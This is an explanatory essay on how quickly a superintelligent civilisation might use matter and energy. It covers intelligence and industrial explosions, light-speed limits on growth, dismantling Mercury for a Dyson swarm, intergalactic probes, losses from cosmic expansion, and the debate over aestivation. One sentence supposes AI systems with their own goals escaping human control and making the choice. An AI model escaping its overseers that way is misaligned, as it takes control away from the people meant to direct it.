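# How fast a superintelligent civilisation would use its resources, and how long the transition would last

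## The question and the terms it needs

In a superintelligent civilisation, machines outperform the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field, and running another copy of such a machine costs almost nothing. Economists, physicists, astronomers and philosophers have written about what such a civilisation might do with the matter and energy within its reach. It might use them quickly, spread their use over a very long time, or wait before using them. The choice affects how long the transition from today's world to that later one would last, and how much of it would happen within one human lifetime.

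Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a useful starting point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and repeats the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. We can then suppose that the price of this labour falls to almost nothing, and that a government drawing up next year's budget controls it.

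By the next morning the ministers can have designs for a better power station, a plan for a mine and a draft treaty with the neighbours, but they have the same power stations, copper and twelve months to work with as before. More thinking improves each option for using these resources, but the ministers still have to choose one. They can put the year's steel and electricity into factories that build more factories, put them into houses and hospitals for people now alive, or hold off until they understand their position better.

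### Why plentiful thinking leaves other things scarce

Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra result that one more unit of an input brings. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a society rich in intelligence will be short of some other input. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference with Amodei's passage on this idea.

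Amodei offers a guess at what the scarce inputs might be. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead, however clever the forecaster. Laws and habits can delay technologies that already work, as they did with supersonic flight. Physical law also sets limits, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. Researchers might learn from cell cultures what now takes live animals, or build a bigger accelerator, but physical laws won't change. The limits that matter in the first year after such AI arrives may therefore be very different from those that matter in the thousandth, so an argument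 about one period doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Thinking also takes physical resources. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that better software could raise "effective compute" (computing power, with efficiency gains counted as extra chips) by a factor of about 10^13 before reaching physical limits. Better chip technology might add a factor of 10^6, making more chips another 10^5, and capturing all the Sun's energy from space a further 10^9. These are rough guesses at ceilings that nobody has come near, but they show that intelligence is not literally limitless. Past some point, a civilisation that wants to think more needs more silicon and more power.

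### Four speeds

Claims that "everything will speed up" conflate at least four quantities: how fast capability grows, how fast physical output grows, how fast resources are depleted, and how fast people's lives change.

Capability is what a society knows how to do. It would grow fastest in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design even better machines. Davidson and colleagues split the process into three feedback loops with different delays. AI can write better AI software, where the main delay is the time needed to train a new model, about three months. It can design better chips, which take many months to enter production and accumulate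 in useful numbers. With robots, it can also build more chips, but new plants take years.

Whether a loop keeps accelerating depends on its returns. If doubling the research effort more than doubles performance, each doubling of performance takes less time than the last. If performance less than doubles, progress slows. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone and about 90% for all three loops together, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

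Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up technology in general, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it probably would, and that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. Their simple model requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and in their conservative scenario research effort still grows ten million-fold. The weak point is that the size of this allowance is an assumption. If some experiments simply take ten years, no amount of extra thinking will shorten them. They answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science can advance quickly while drug trials remain slow. That seems right as far as it goes, but a decade whose gains were mostly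 in mathematics would be unlike an ordinary century of technological progress.

*Technological maturity* is the point, in principle, where capability growth ends because a civilisation has developed nearly every technology that is physically possible and worth having. A mature civilisation could keep building for billions of years with nothing important left to invent.

Physical output is the quantity of goods, machines and energy that an economy produces. An *industrial explosion* is a period in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves, so that physical output grows far faster than today. At present human labour limits this growth, because new machines are of little use without people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to remove that limit, but only gradually at first, since people must help to build the first capable robots. Capability could therefore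 advance rapidly for some years while the number of factories barely grew.

A natural measure of growth is the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. For steady growth at a yearly rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", it doubles in about 2.6 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly one year.

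Depletion is the rate at which resources are permanently lost. It depends on where output draws its inputs as well as on how much output there is. A deposit that would last a million years at the present rate of use would be gone in about 340 years if use doubled every 23 years, and in under twenty if use doubled every year. But an economy can also grow a lot with little depletion, for example by using sunlight. Humanity's energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, and collectors over less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times as much energy as humanity uses. Depletion can also happen without any output, because stars burn their hydrogen whether or not any industry uses the light.

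The fourth speed is how often people living through these changes must revise their work, habits and institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate it by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They point out that if everything sped up together, history would run the same course in less time. The problem is what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, learning and parliamentary calendars don't. They liken this to a century with all the technological change of the last one, in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

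Daily life and industrial output can change by very different amounts. A new weapon or a cure for ageing could transform lives while using very little steel, whereas a thousandfold growth of industry in deserts and in orbit might leave daily life much as it was. How much growth affects people depends partly on what extra wealth can buy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in an essay in *Utilitas*, observes that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically higher well-being than many people of far more modest means. He adds that this might change, because new technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it's not obvious that people would soon have enough of either.

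The *transition period* runs from the arrival of AI that can replace human researchers until the pace of change has settled into a new state. Davidson and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for the handover of AI research from people to machines. They suggest that the handover starts when adding 1% more AI workers speeds up research a tenth as much as adding 1% more humans, and ends when it speeds up research nine-tenths as much. That handover might take months or decades. The wider transition would presumably outlast it, since factories, laws and habits would still have to catch up.

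### Stocks that keep and flows that do not

A stock, such as ore in the ground or hydrogen in a giant planet, will still be there in a thousand years if nobody uses it. Starlight is a flow, so any that isn't collected today is lost. The ecological economist Herman Daly writes in *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy* that sunlight is practically endless in total but nobody can make it arrive faster, whereas people can use up the limited supply of minerals and fossil fuels as quickly as they like.

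Catching the flow takes collectors, and collectors take material from the stock. Daly follows an earlier economist, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who set the Cadillac against the plough: the same concentrated metal and fuel can go into a luxury or into a tool that helps later people live off sunlight. Daly concludes that societies should draw down the stock slowly, at a rate just sufficient for a good life. Bostrom starts from the flow and feels the opposite pull. Stars throughout the local supercluster of galaxies are pouring out energy that an advanced civilisation could have used, and each century of delay wastes more of it. (He does not end up recommending haste, because on his main argument even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs a very long delay.)

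The two positions are partly compatible, since a civilisation that used its stock early to build collectors would go some way towards satisfying both. The main disagreement is over how scarce the stock is. Daly treats the Earth's concentrated materials as the limiting factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon, and that valuable minerals have hardly ever run out. Daly's stock also includes both fuels, which burning destroys, and metals, which survive as scrap. A civilisation with abundant energy and robot labour could recover metal from scrap and low-grade rock, so his limit would probably constrain it much less than it constrains a society running on coal and oil.

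Some resources are neither purely stocks nor purely flows. A star is a stock of hydrogen that fusion turns into a flow of energy, and only a civilisation able to dismantle stars could slow the loss of hydrogen. Distant galaxies keep their matter, but the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. A civilisation's *reachable resources*, the matter and energy it could ever get to, therefore shrink while it waits.

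### Three answers, and who might give them

A civilisation might use its resources early because uncollected starlight is lost and a rival may take the rest first. It might instead spread them out over time, either from prudence, as Daly recommends, or because its members want no more than they have. It might also wait. Some philosophers propose a long reflection, in which humanity makes itself safe and then decides what to do before doing anything irreversible. Others have discussed aestivation, in which a civilisation gathers resources early and leaves them unused until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy.

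"Use" can mean either gathering resources or consuming them, and the difference matters for aestivation. A civilisation could seize every star within reach as fast as physics allowed, then consume almost nothing for aeons. A distant astronomer would see this as a rush for resources, though the civilisation's own citizens might think they were being thrifty.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. A person can enjoy only so much consumption in one life, while a government also has to consider other states. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian states might sustain a higher *reinvestment share* (the part of output that goes into building more productive capacity) and so outgrow democracies, perhaps decisively. A coordinated civilisation, in which one power dominates or the great powers agree to share control, could keep to a slow plan without fear of being outgrown by a rival.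 If AI systems with their own goals escaped human control, they might make the choice instead. Human impatience and contentment would then be poor guides to the pace, because such systems might not share them.

### What the evidence can show

Nobody has observed a superintelligent civilisation, so all the evidence is indirect, and much of it bears on only one of the four speeds. Physics sets upper bounds, such as how much energy a star yields and how quickly heat can escape from a machine, but these don't show whether anyone would want to go that fast. Astronomers can look for older civilisations that have done the most conspicuous things, like enclosing their stars. Finding none is hard to interpret, because it is consistent with either universal restraint or the absence of other civilisations.

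Industrial statistics record how much equipment, material and energy today's factories need to produce a given output. Economists can use them to work out a doubling time for an economy with free labour, assuming its techniques resemble ours. They can use economic theory to work out how much a society with given preferences would save or spend, but they need other evidence for the preferences themselves. Some of it comes from studying lottery winners, states that strike oil, and goods such as artificial light that became thousands of times cheaper. These cases show real behaviour, but only by humans and on a far smaller scale than that of a superintelligent civilisation.

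The theory of competition covers when a party that holds back loses out to one that doesn't. This matters because a preference for slowness has no effect if the parties that hold it disappear. Ethical argument is about what pace would be right, and it helps predict conduct only to the extent that those in charge act on it. History and expert forecasts are the most direct evidence on how long a transition might take. But the historical cases all ran at the speed of human labour and thought, and the forecasters have never been able to check their judgement against an event of this kind.

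## How fast physics would let a civilisation use its resources

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 19 trillion times as much. Growth by that factor takes about 44 doublings, so humanity's energy use would match the Sun's whole output in about 44 years if it doubled every year, or about 1,100 years if it doubled every 25.

The slower pace is close to the historical one. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that world energy use grew by about 2.6% a year from 1850 to 2015, and by about 2.0% a year over the last forty years of that period. Those rates give doubling times of 27 and 35 years. The exact starting point hardly matters, because starting from the 12 trillion watts that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for humanity's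 present power in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) adds less than one doubling.

On Earth, growth would cause overheating much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite a 1975 estimate by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner that using 2.1 × 10^15 watts, only seven doublings from now, would warm the planet by about one degree. They calculate that 10^16 to 10^17 watts might warm it by 12 degrees, which they take as a rough limit for human survival. At historical growth rates, energy use would reach these levels between about 2260 and 2400; if it doubled every year, it would reach them in roughly a decade. Solar power helps somewhat, since sunlight warms the ground anyway, but collectors would eventually have to cover an unreasonable share of the planet. Most of the 44 doublings would therefore have to happen in space.

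A civilisation could release energy faster than the Sun does, for instance by fusing the hydrogen in Jupiter, which holds about as much energy as the Sun radiates in 75 million years. If demand kept doubling every year after reaching the Sun's output, the hydrogen would last about 25 years.

### The light-speed limit on growth

By Ord's figures, the Milky Way gives off about 100 billion times as much light as the Sun, and all the galaxies that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach give off about a billion times as much as the Milky Way. An industry already using all the Sun's output would need only 37 more doublings to use the Milky Way's, and another 30 to use that of all the reachable galaxies. If it doubled every year, it would need all the starlight in the reachable universe after about 111 years. It couldn't collect that much so soon, because even light takes tens of thousands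 of years to cross the Milky Way.

A civilisation's growth rate has to fall as its territory expands, because it cannot spread faster than light. Suppose it spreads in every direction at the speed of light, c, and immediately uses everything it reaches. Its territory is a sphere of radius r, with a volume of (4/3)πr³. Each year the sphere gains a shell of volume 4πr² × c. Dividing the gain by the volume gives a growth rate of 3c/r, or 3/r per year if r is measured in light-years.

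Once a civilisation's territory reaches a radius of 150 light-years, it can grow by at most 2% a year. Growth of 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, has to end at about 11 light-years. A civilisation that doubled its resources every year would have to stop doing so at about 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun.

From then on the volume grows only with the cube of time, a rule that Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also uses in *Space races* (2018). Each doubling takes about 26% of the time already passed, however much the civilisation wants more resources. After a thousand years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after ten thousand years, 2,600. Real expansion would be slower, since ships travel slower than light and the Milky Way is a thin disc. Once a civilisation has filled the thickness of the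 disc it can spread only sideways, so its maximum growth rate falls to 2c/r.

If energy use kept growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate of recent decades, it would match the output of the whole Milky Way in under 3,000 years, long before anyone could cross the galaxy. Exponential growth in the use of matter and energy could last only a few thousand years at familiar rates, and only decades at the fastest rates. The limit doesn't apply to everything people value, since a civilisation might keep finding better uses for each joule.

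Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, applies the same barrier to depletion in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007). The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so he concludes that our descendants could not use up its material in less than 100,000 years. The Virgo cluster of galaxies is about 60 million light-years away, so using that up would take at least 60 million years. (The Sun lies well inside the disc, so the strict minimum for the Milky Way is nearer 75,000 years.)

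These minimum times hold for any technology that obeys relativity. Tipler's forecast that spacefaring life would consume everything, like "a horde of locusts", is much more speculative. It depends on his view that survival requires converting ever more matter into energy, so no government would have reason to stop it. His travel times are also much longer than the minimum. He estimates that self-copying probes would take a few million years to cover the Milky Way at a tenth of light speed, and up to 100 million years with today's rockets.

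### Taking Mercury apart

We can't infer from the speed of light how quickly a civilisation could build the equipment it needs. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg work through one possible programme in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). To find out how easily aliens could have reached us, they ask what humans could do. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to look for techniques that don't yet exist but fit known physics and that people might plausibly develop. They make two broad assumptions: that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform.

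The programme begins with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors around a star that together capture most of its light. Mercury supplies the material. Half its mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for mirrors. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use the power to mine rock, launch it into space and turn it into collectors, which send back power for more mining.

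Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power at Mercury, and that a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet while the rest goes into processing or is lost. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for collectors, and that it takes five years to turn a load of rock into collectors in the right orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

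Growing from the first square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. That's faster than the one-year doubling time that Binder estimates for a fully automated economy. It is theoretically possible because sunlight near Mercury is so strong that, with the paper's figures, one collector supplies enough energy in a year to lift the material for more than a hundred others. The five-year delay, which is an assumption, then slows growth the most. The calculation also sets no limit on how quickly the mining machines could multiply.

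Heat is another difficulty. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core, but the work itself would release far more heat than the core holds. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If most of this happens in four years, and lifting uses only a tenth of the power, the other nine-tenths becomes roughly 10^23 watts of heat. To radiate that much, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 13,000 degrees, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface. The machines would have to do most of the processing in orbit, with enormous radiators, or work much more slowly. So 31 years looks optimistic. But even if the job took a thousand times as long, about 31,000 years, that would still be short compared with the time needed to cross the Milky Way.

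### Launching probes to other galaxies

Once the swarm exists, it powers launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other machines from local rock. The launchers get the probe up to speed, so it needs fuel only to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three kinds of rocket for slowing down. They assume two probes are sent to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, because even a grain of dust could destroy a probe moving that fast.

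| Rocket used for braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Each launch time is how long the launchers would need the swarm's entire output. The six hours in the paper's title is the longest launch time for the small replicator.

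The results in the table depend heavily on the size of the replicator. The 30-gram figure is inspired by natural replicators such as acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram yet grow into trees that make more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from the engineer Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 design for a probe that would take 500 years to copy itself. Nobody has built a replicator of either size. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. If large dust grains were ten times as common, it would be hard for probes to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own.

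After arriving in a galaxy, a replicator would build a new Dyson swarm and send probes to the galaxy's other stars. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly all of them. Sandberg uses an estimate of about 40 years for putting a new system's resources to work. Travel between galaxies would take far longer. Ord calculates that a civilisation expanding at light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within its range, and about 100 billion years to reach 99% of them. So even if the launch took only an afternoon, the civilisation's use of the resources it reached would be spread over many times the present age of the universe.

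More power wouldn't shorten travel times by much. A probe at 99% of light speed can go at most about 1% faster, and the hazards increase steeply with speed. Sandberg calculates that at 94% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe, around a hundred times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth.

Calculations like these show what is possible but don't predict what anyone would choose. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a humanity that badly wants to settle the universe, though they don't expect a whole society to focus on a single goal. They argue that the project would take so little energy that a civilisation lasting a million years could use nearly all its energy to amuse itself and still power the launches with the rest.

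A civilisation could also expand fast without consuming much of what it reaches. Sandberg finds that powering the expansion would take only a tiny fraction of the resources it brings within reach. How fast a civilisation would burn the matter it reached, if it wanted to, is much less certain. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), by the physicist S. Jay Olson, models civilisations that do burn it. In his scenarios, they turn 1% to 5% of the universe's matter into radiation over many billions of years, perhaps by feeding it into microscopic black holes. He calls his estimates of how much they would consume, and how quickly, "effectively pure guesses".

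### What a year of delay costs

If a civilisation could do all this but waited, it would lose some resources for good. The largest loss comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Light leaving the Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but nothing that leaves today or later will ever reach galaxies beyond that distance. Measured on a grid that stretches along with space, this boundary moves inwards by about one light-year a year. By the same formula as before, 3c/r, the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year.

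Ord estimates that about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach move out of reach each year as the universe expands. A civilisation that delayed by a million years would lose about 0.02% of them. It would lose 2% by delaying a hundred million years, 20% by delaying a billion and 80% by delaying ten billion. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group would still be within reach, because gravity holds them together against the expansion.

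Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Ord argues that the proportion lost is what matters for most purposes. A year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster, or the civilisation more likely to survive until launch, by even one part in 5 billion. Sandberg reaches a similar result for speed alone. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, increasing the speed by about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait.

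In *Eternity in six hours*, probes launched at half the speed of light reach only 116 million galaxies, against 4.1 billion at 99% of light speed. A civilisation that rushed to launch slow probes could therefore lose far more than one that spent a million years developing fast ones. Sandberg reports that a probe travelling at half the speed of light could go 86% further if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed. It could then reach more than six times as many galaxies, but still far fewer than the fast probes.

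Other estimates of the boundary are similar. Astronomers describe such distances by redshift, the amount by which the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does, which means that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already out of reach. An earlier calculation by Gott and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe* (2005), gives 1.69.

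All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, which recent measurements have put in some doubt. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), which uses a large survey by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, reports a deviation from the standard model of about three standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 tries, but physicists usually ask for stronger evidence before they claim a discovery. Turyshev's review of the same data, *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026), calls the mismatch mild. If dark energy faded enough for the acceleration to stop, distant galaxies would stay within reach for longer, and a civilisation would lose fewer of them by delaying. Stronger dark energy would have the opposite effect.

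The other loss from delay is starlight. The Sun turns about 7 parts in 10^14 of its mass into radiation each year, a share around 3,000 times smaller than the yearly loss to cosmic expansion. But most of the Sun's mass will never become light, so this comparison understates the loss from delay if a civilisation can use only light. In that case, each year of delay wastes about one part in 10 billion of the light the Sun will give off in its lifetime, roughly half the proportional loss from expansion.

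A civilisation with better technology would have less reason to worry about wasted starlight. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, whereas stars radiate less than 0.1% of theirs. If a civilisation could do this with ordinary matter, the starlight it missed would be a trivial part of its energy supply. The waste is still very large in absolute terms, since every second the Sun gives off as much energy as humanity would use in 600,000 years at the present rate. Yet a thousand-year pause would put only about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach and waste about one ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime output of light.

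## Whether waiting pays, and what the sky shows

If a thousand-year pause loses so little, a far longer one might even be beneficial. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation wanting to compute as much as possible should aestivate, leaving nearly all its matter unused for hundreds of billions of years. The word comes from animals that sleep through hot summers. They offer the idea as an answer to the Fermi question of why we have seen no trace of other civilisations in such an old universe. On this view, aliens may exist but be dormant.

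### The price of erasing a bit

The argument starts from a rule that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases an amount of heat, E, of at least

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The ln 2 arises because the bit has two possible values before erasure and only one, 0, afterwards. Its entropy, a measure of disorder, therefore falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so entropy must rise by at least that much elsewhere. If the entropy leaves as heat, the amount of heat is the entropy multiplied by T.

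Computers can avoid most of this energy use. Any calculation can run reversibly: the machine keeps its intermediate results and then retraces its steps, so it erases almost nothing. But errors occur in every memory, and correcting an error means erasing a wrong bit. Sandberg and his co-authors conclude that even the most advanced civilisation would have to keep using energy to erase bits until its energy ran out.

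How far the energy goes depends on T. The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.725 kelvin. At that temperature an erasure costs 2.61 × 10^-23 joules, as Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, calculates, so one joule pays for about 4 × 10^22 erasures. (Today's logic gates use some 60 million times the minimum, counting losses at the power station, so engineers can gain a great deal before the temperature of the sky matters.)

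The background cools as the universe expands. On the figures in the aestivation paper it halves in temperature about every 14 billion years. It can't cool for ever, because the accelerating expansion creates a horizon that gives off its own very faint radiation, at about 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin. The background will fall to that level in about 1.4 trillion years. An erasure will then cost 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, and one joule will pay for about 4 × 10^52 of them. The gain is simply the ratio of the two temperatures:

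2.725 / (2.67 × 10^-30) ≈ 10^30

A 10^30-fold gain from waiting makes the size of a civilisation's territory almost irrelevant. Sandberg and colleagues point out that converting the Earth's mass to energy at the end of the wait would power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today.

Their later calculations give smaller gains, because a civilisation heats itself as it uses energy. In these calculations, the civilisation spreads its machinery across a supercluster of galaxies and turns the ordinary matter there into energy. The faster it uses that energy, the hotter it runs, and using it 10,000 times more slowly yields only ten times as many erasures in total.

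| How long the fuel has to last | Working temperature | Erasures per joule, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 years | 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin | about 360,000 times as many |
| 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^-8 kelvin | about 270 million times as many |
| No practical limit | close to 10^-30 kelvin | about 10^30 times as many |

The 10^33 years in the top row allow for the possibility that protons, and with them all ordinary matter, eventually decay. The paper calls the middle row more realistic. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling doesn't help, and the sky will be that cold in about 270 billion years. But this version requires matter to last far longer than anyone can be sure it will. In the bottom row, the civilisation would have to pause for a hundred quadrillion years after every erasure while the heat drained away. The well-known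 10^30 gain is therefore an upper limit, and a gain of between a hundred thousand and a billion seems a better guide to the benefit of waiting.

None of this is a reason for a short wait. Over a million years the cosmic microwave background cools by less than 0.01%, while a civilisation that put off settling other galaxies for that long would lose about 0.02% of those within reach. The argument concerns what a civilisation does with its resources once it has them, so it does not imply that the first thousand or million years after superintelligence arrives would be any slower.

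### The case against waiting

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reject the hypothesis's thermodynamics. Charles Bennett, of IBM, is one of the founders of the physics of computation; Robin Hanson is an economist and Jess Riedel a physicist. They argue that a civilisation could put its entropy somewhere other than the sky. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to expel entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature T, and T is the sky's temperature only if the entropy goes there.

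Suppose the civilisation owns two large bodies, one hot and one cold. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine's work to erase bits, and put the unwanted entropy into the colder body. It can go on doing so until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is the most they could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in this formula, so the civilisation can erase the same number of bits today or in a trillion years. What it spends is the gap between the entropy its matter has and the entropy it could have. Physicists call this gap negentropy, and one bit of it pays for the erasure of one bit of error at any date.

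The present universe is full of such gaps. Stars at thousands of degrees sit in nearly empty space at three degrees above absolute zero, and there is still hydrogen left to fuse. Bennett and colleagues find that waiting is worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used that matter up, in the sense that everything it owns has settled to a single temperature.

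After that the remaining resource is the difference between the warm matter and the cooling sky. If the matter starts at temperature T_R, has heat capacity C, and the sky is at T, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For matter at 300 kelvin, the bracket is about 104 under today's sky and about 10^32 under the coldest future sky, so the gain of 10^30 reappears. An impatient civilisation would lose this gain by cooling its matter to 2.7 kelvin now. Cooling it further in small steps as the sky cooled would yield almost nothing, because the yield of each step shrinks with the square of the temperature drop. The comment suggests that the civilisation could get around this by building a big empty box, trapping some of today's background radiation inside, and using the box as a new cold body. It could keep building boxes until it ran out of matter.

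Sandberg and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply, but Sandberg confirmed to Bennett's group, before the group published, that their summary of the argument was fair. The original paper also nearly concedes the point. It says that a civilisation could use an ordered reservoir instead of energy to erase information, but that making one would take work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". Bennett's group objects that such reservoirs are everywhere.

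A second difficulty, which comes from a footnote in the aestivation paper, is that giant black holes are already far colder than the sky. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, so in principle each joule of heat dropped into it would allow some 4 × 10^16 times as many erasures as a joule radiated into space. The hole could probably absorb heat this efficiently only very slowly. Still, a civilisation that wanted a cold place to put its heat could start looking for such a black hole now, instead of waiting for the sky to cool.

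The objection looks right that a computing civilisation needn't lie idle today, but it leaves much of the original argument intact. A civilisation with perfect engines could use up its local differences now, keep its energy, and still do the extra computing that a colder sky allows. Real engines lose some energy to the sky, and energy lost now yields less computation than it would later, so a civilisation planning a trillion years ahead would still have a reason to be thrifty. Bennett's group adds that neither side has modelled the real far future, in which the thinning radiation might absorb heat too slowly, or too little of it, for the extra computing to be possible.

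A civilisation could also save resources by working slowly. Hanson notes in his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that the entropy each computing step produces is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it, so aliens might well run their machines slowly. But they would want to start soon and stay active enough to watch for attackers. The best reading of the physics is therefore that a civilisation would start early and then use its resources very slowly.

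### Even sleepers would have to gather first

Both sides of the dispute expect a rapid early phase. In the aestivation paper, civilisations expand over a large volume and leave automatic guards behind before going quiet. The objectors argue that the cooling sky is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is inert and already used up.

The aestivation paper and Bennett's group differ over whether a waiting civilisation could let the stars burn. The paper concludes that a civilisation able to convert any mass into energy could, because stars turn so little of their mass into light. It adds that if they lost more, it would have been rational to stop or enclose them, and astronomers would have noticed. Bennett's group counts negentropy instead of mass, and a shining star destroys negentropy as its light spreads into cold space. To save it, a civilisation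 would have to capture the light or put the star out. The group suggests, apparently as a joke, that dark matter would be an excellent way to store a universe's worth of fuel. A civilisation that could use only fusion, rather than convert any mass into energy, would have the same reason to intervene.

Other losses would take more drastic action to prevent. Collisions between galaxies throw gas, stars and dark matter out of reach. The aestivation paper estimates that steering a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would release as much light as 500 trillion Suns, or about 5,000 Milky Ways. Pulling in matter from beyond the home supercluster would be just as conspicuous. Astronomers see neither, so the paper concludes that any dormant civilisations nearby must either care only about their own neighbourhood or be willing to let distant colonies drift apart.

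The forum post *Hidden universal expansion*, by a co-author of the paper, goes further and grants that sleepers should have machines gathering gas and stopping stars from drifting away, which makes it hard to explain why we don't see them. A commenter in an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* raised a related problem. If wasted starlight is too trivial to bother with, the sleepers have little reason to stop an impatient neighbour from building collectors around those stars, and such a neighbour would be visible.

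### What astronomers have looked for

A civilisation that captures a star's light has to release the energy again, because matter that keeps absorbing energy at the rate a star supplies it soon flies apart. A Dyson swarm should therefore glow with waste heat, at infrared wavelengths if it is roughly as warm as a planet.

The largest search for whole galaxies of this kind used infrared maps of the sky from WISE, a NASA space telescope. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies re-emitted more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat. About fifty had infrared output consistent with a figure above 50%, though dust around young stars can produce the same glow. The result rules out nearly complete conversion in that sample, but the search would have missed a civilisation using a tenth of its galaxy's light.

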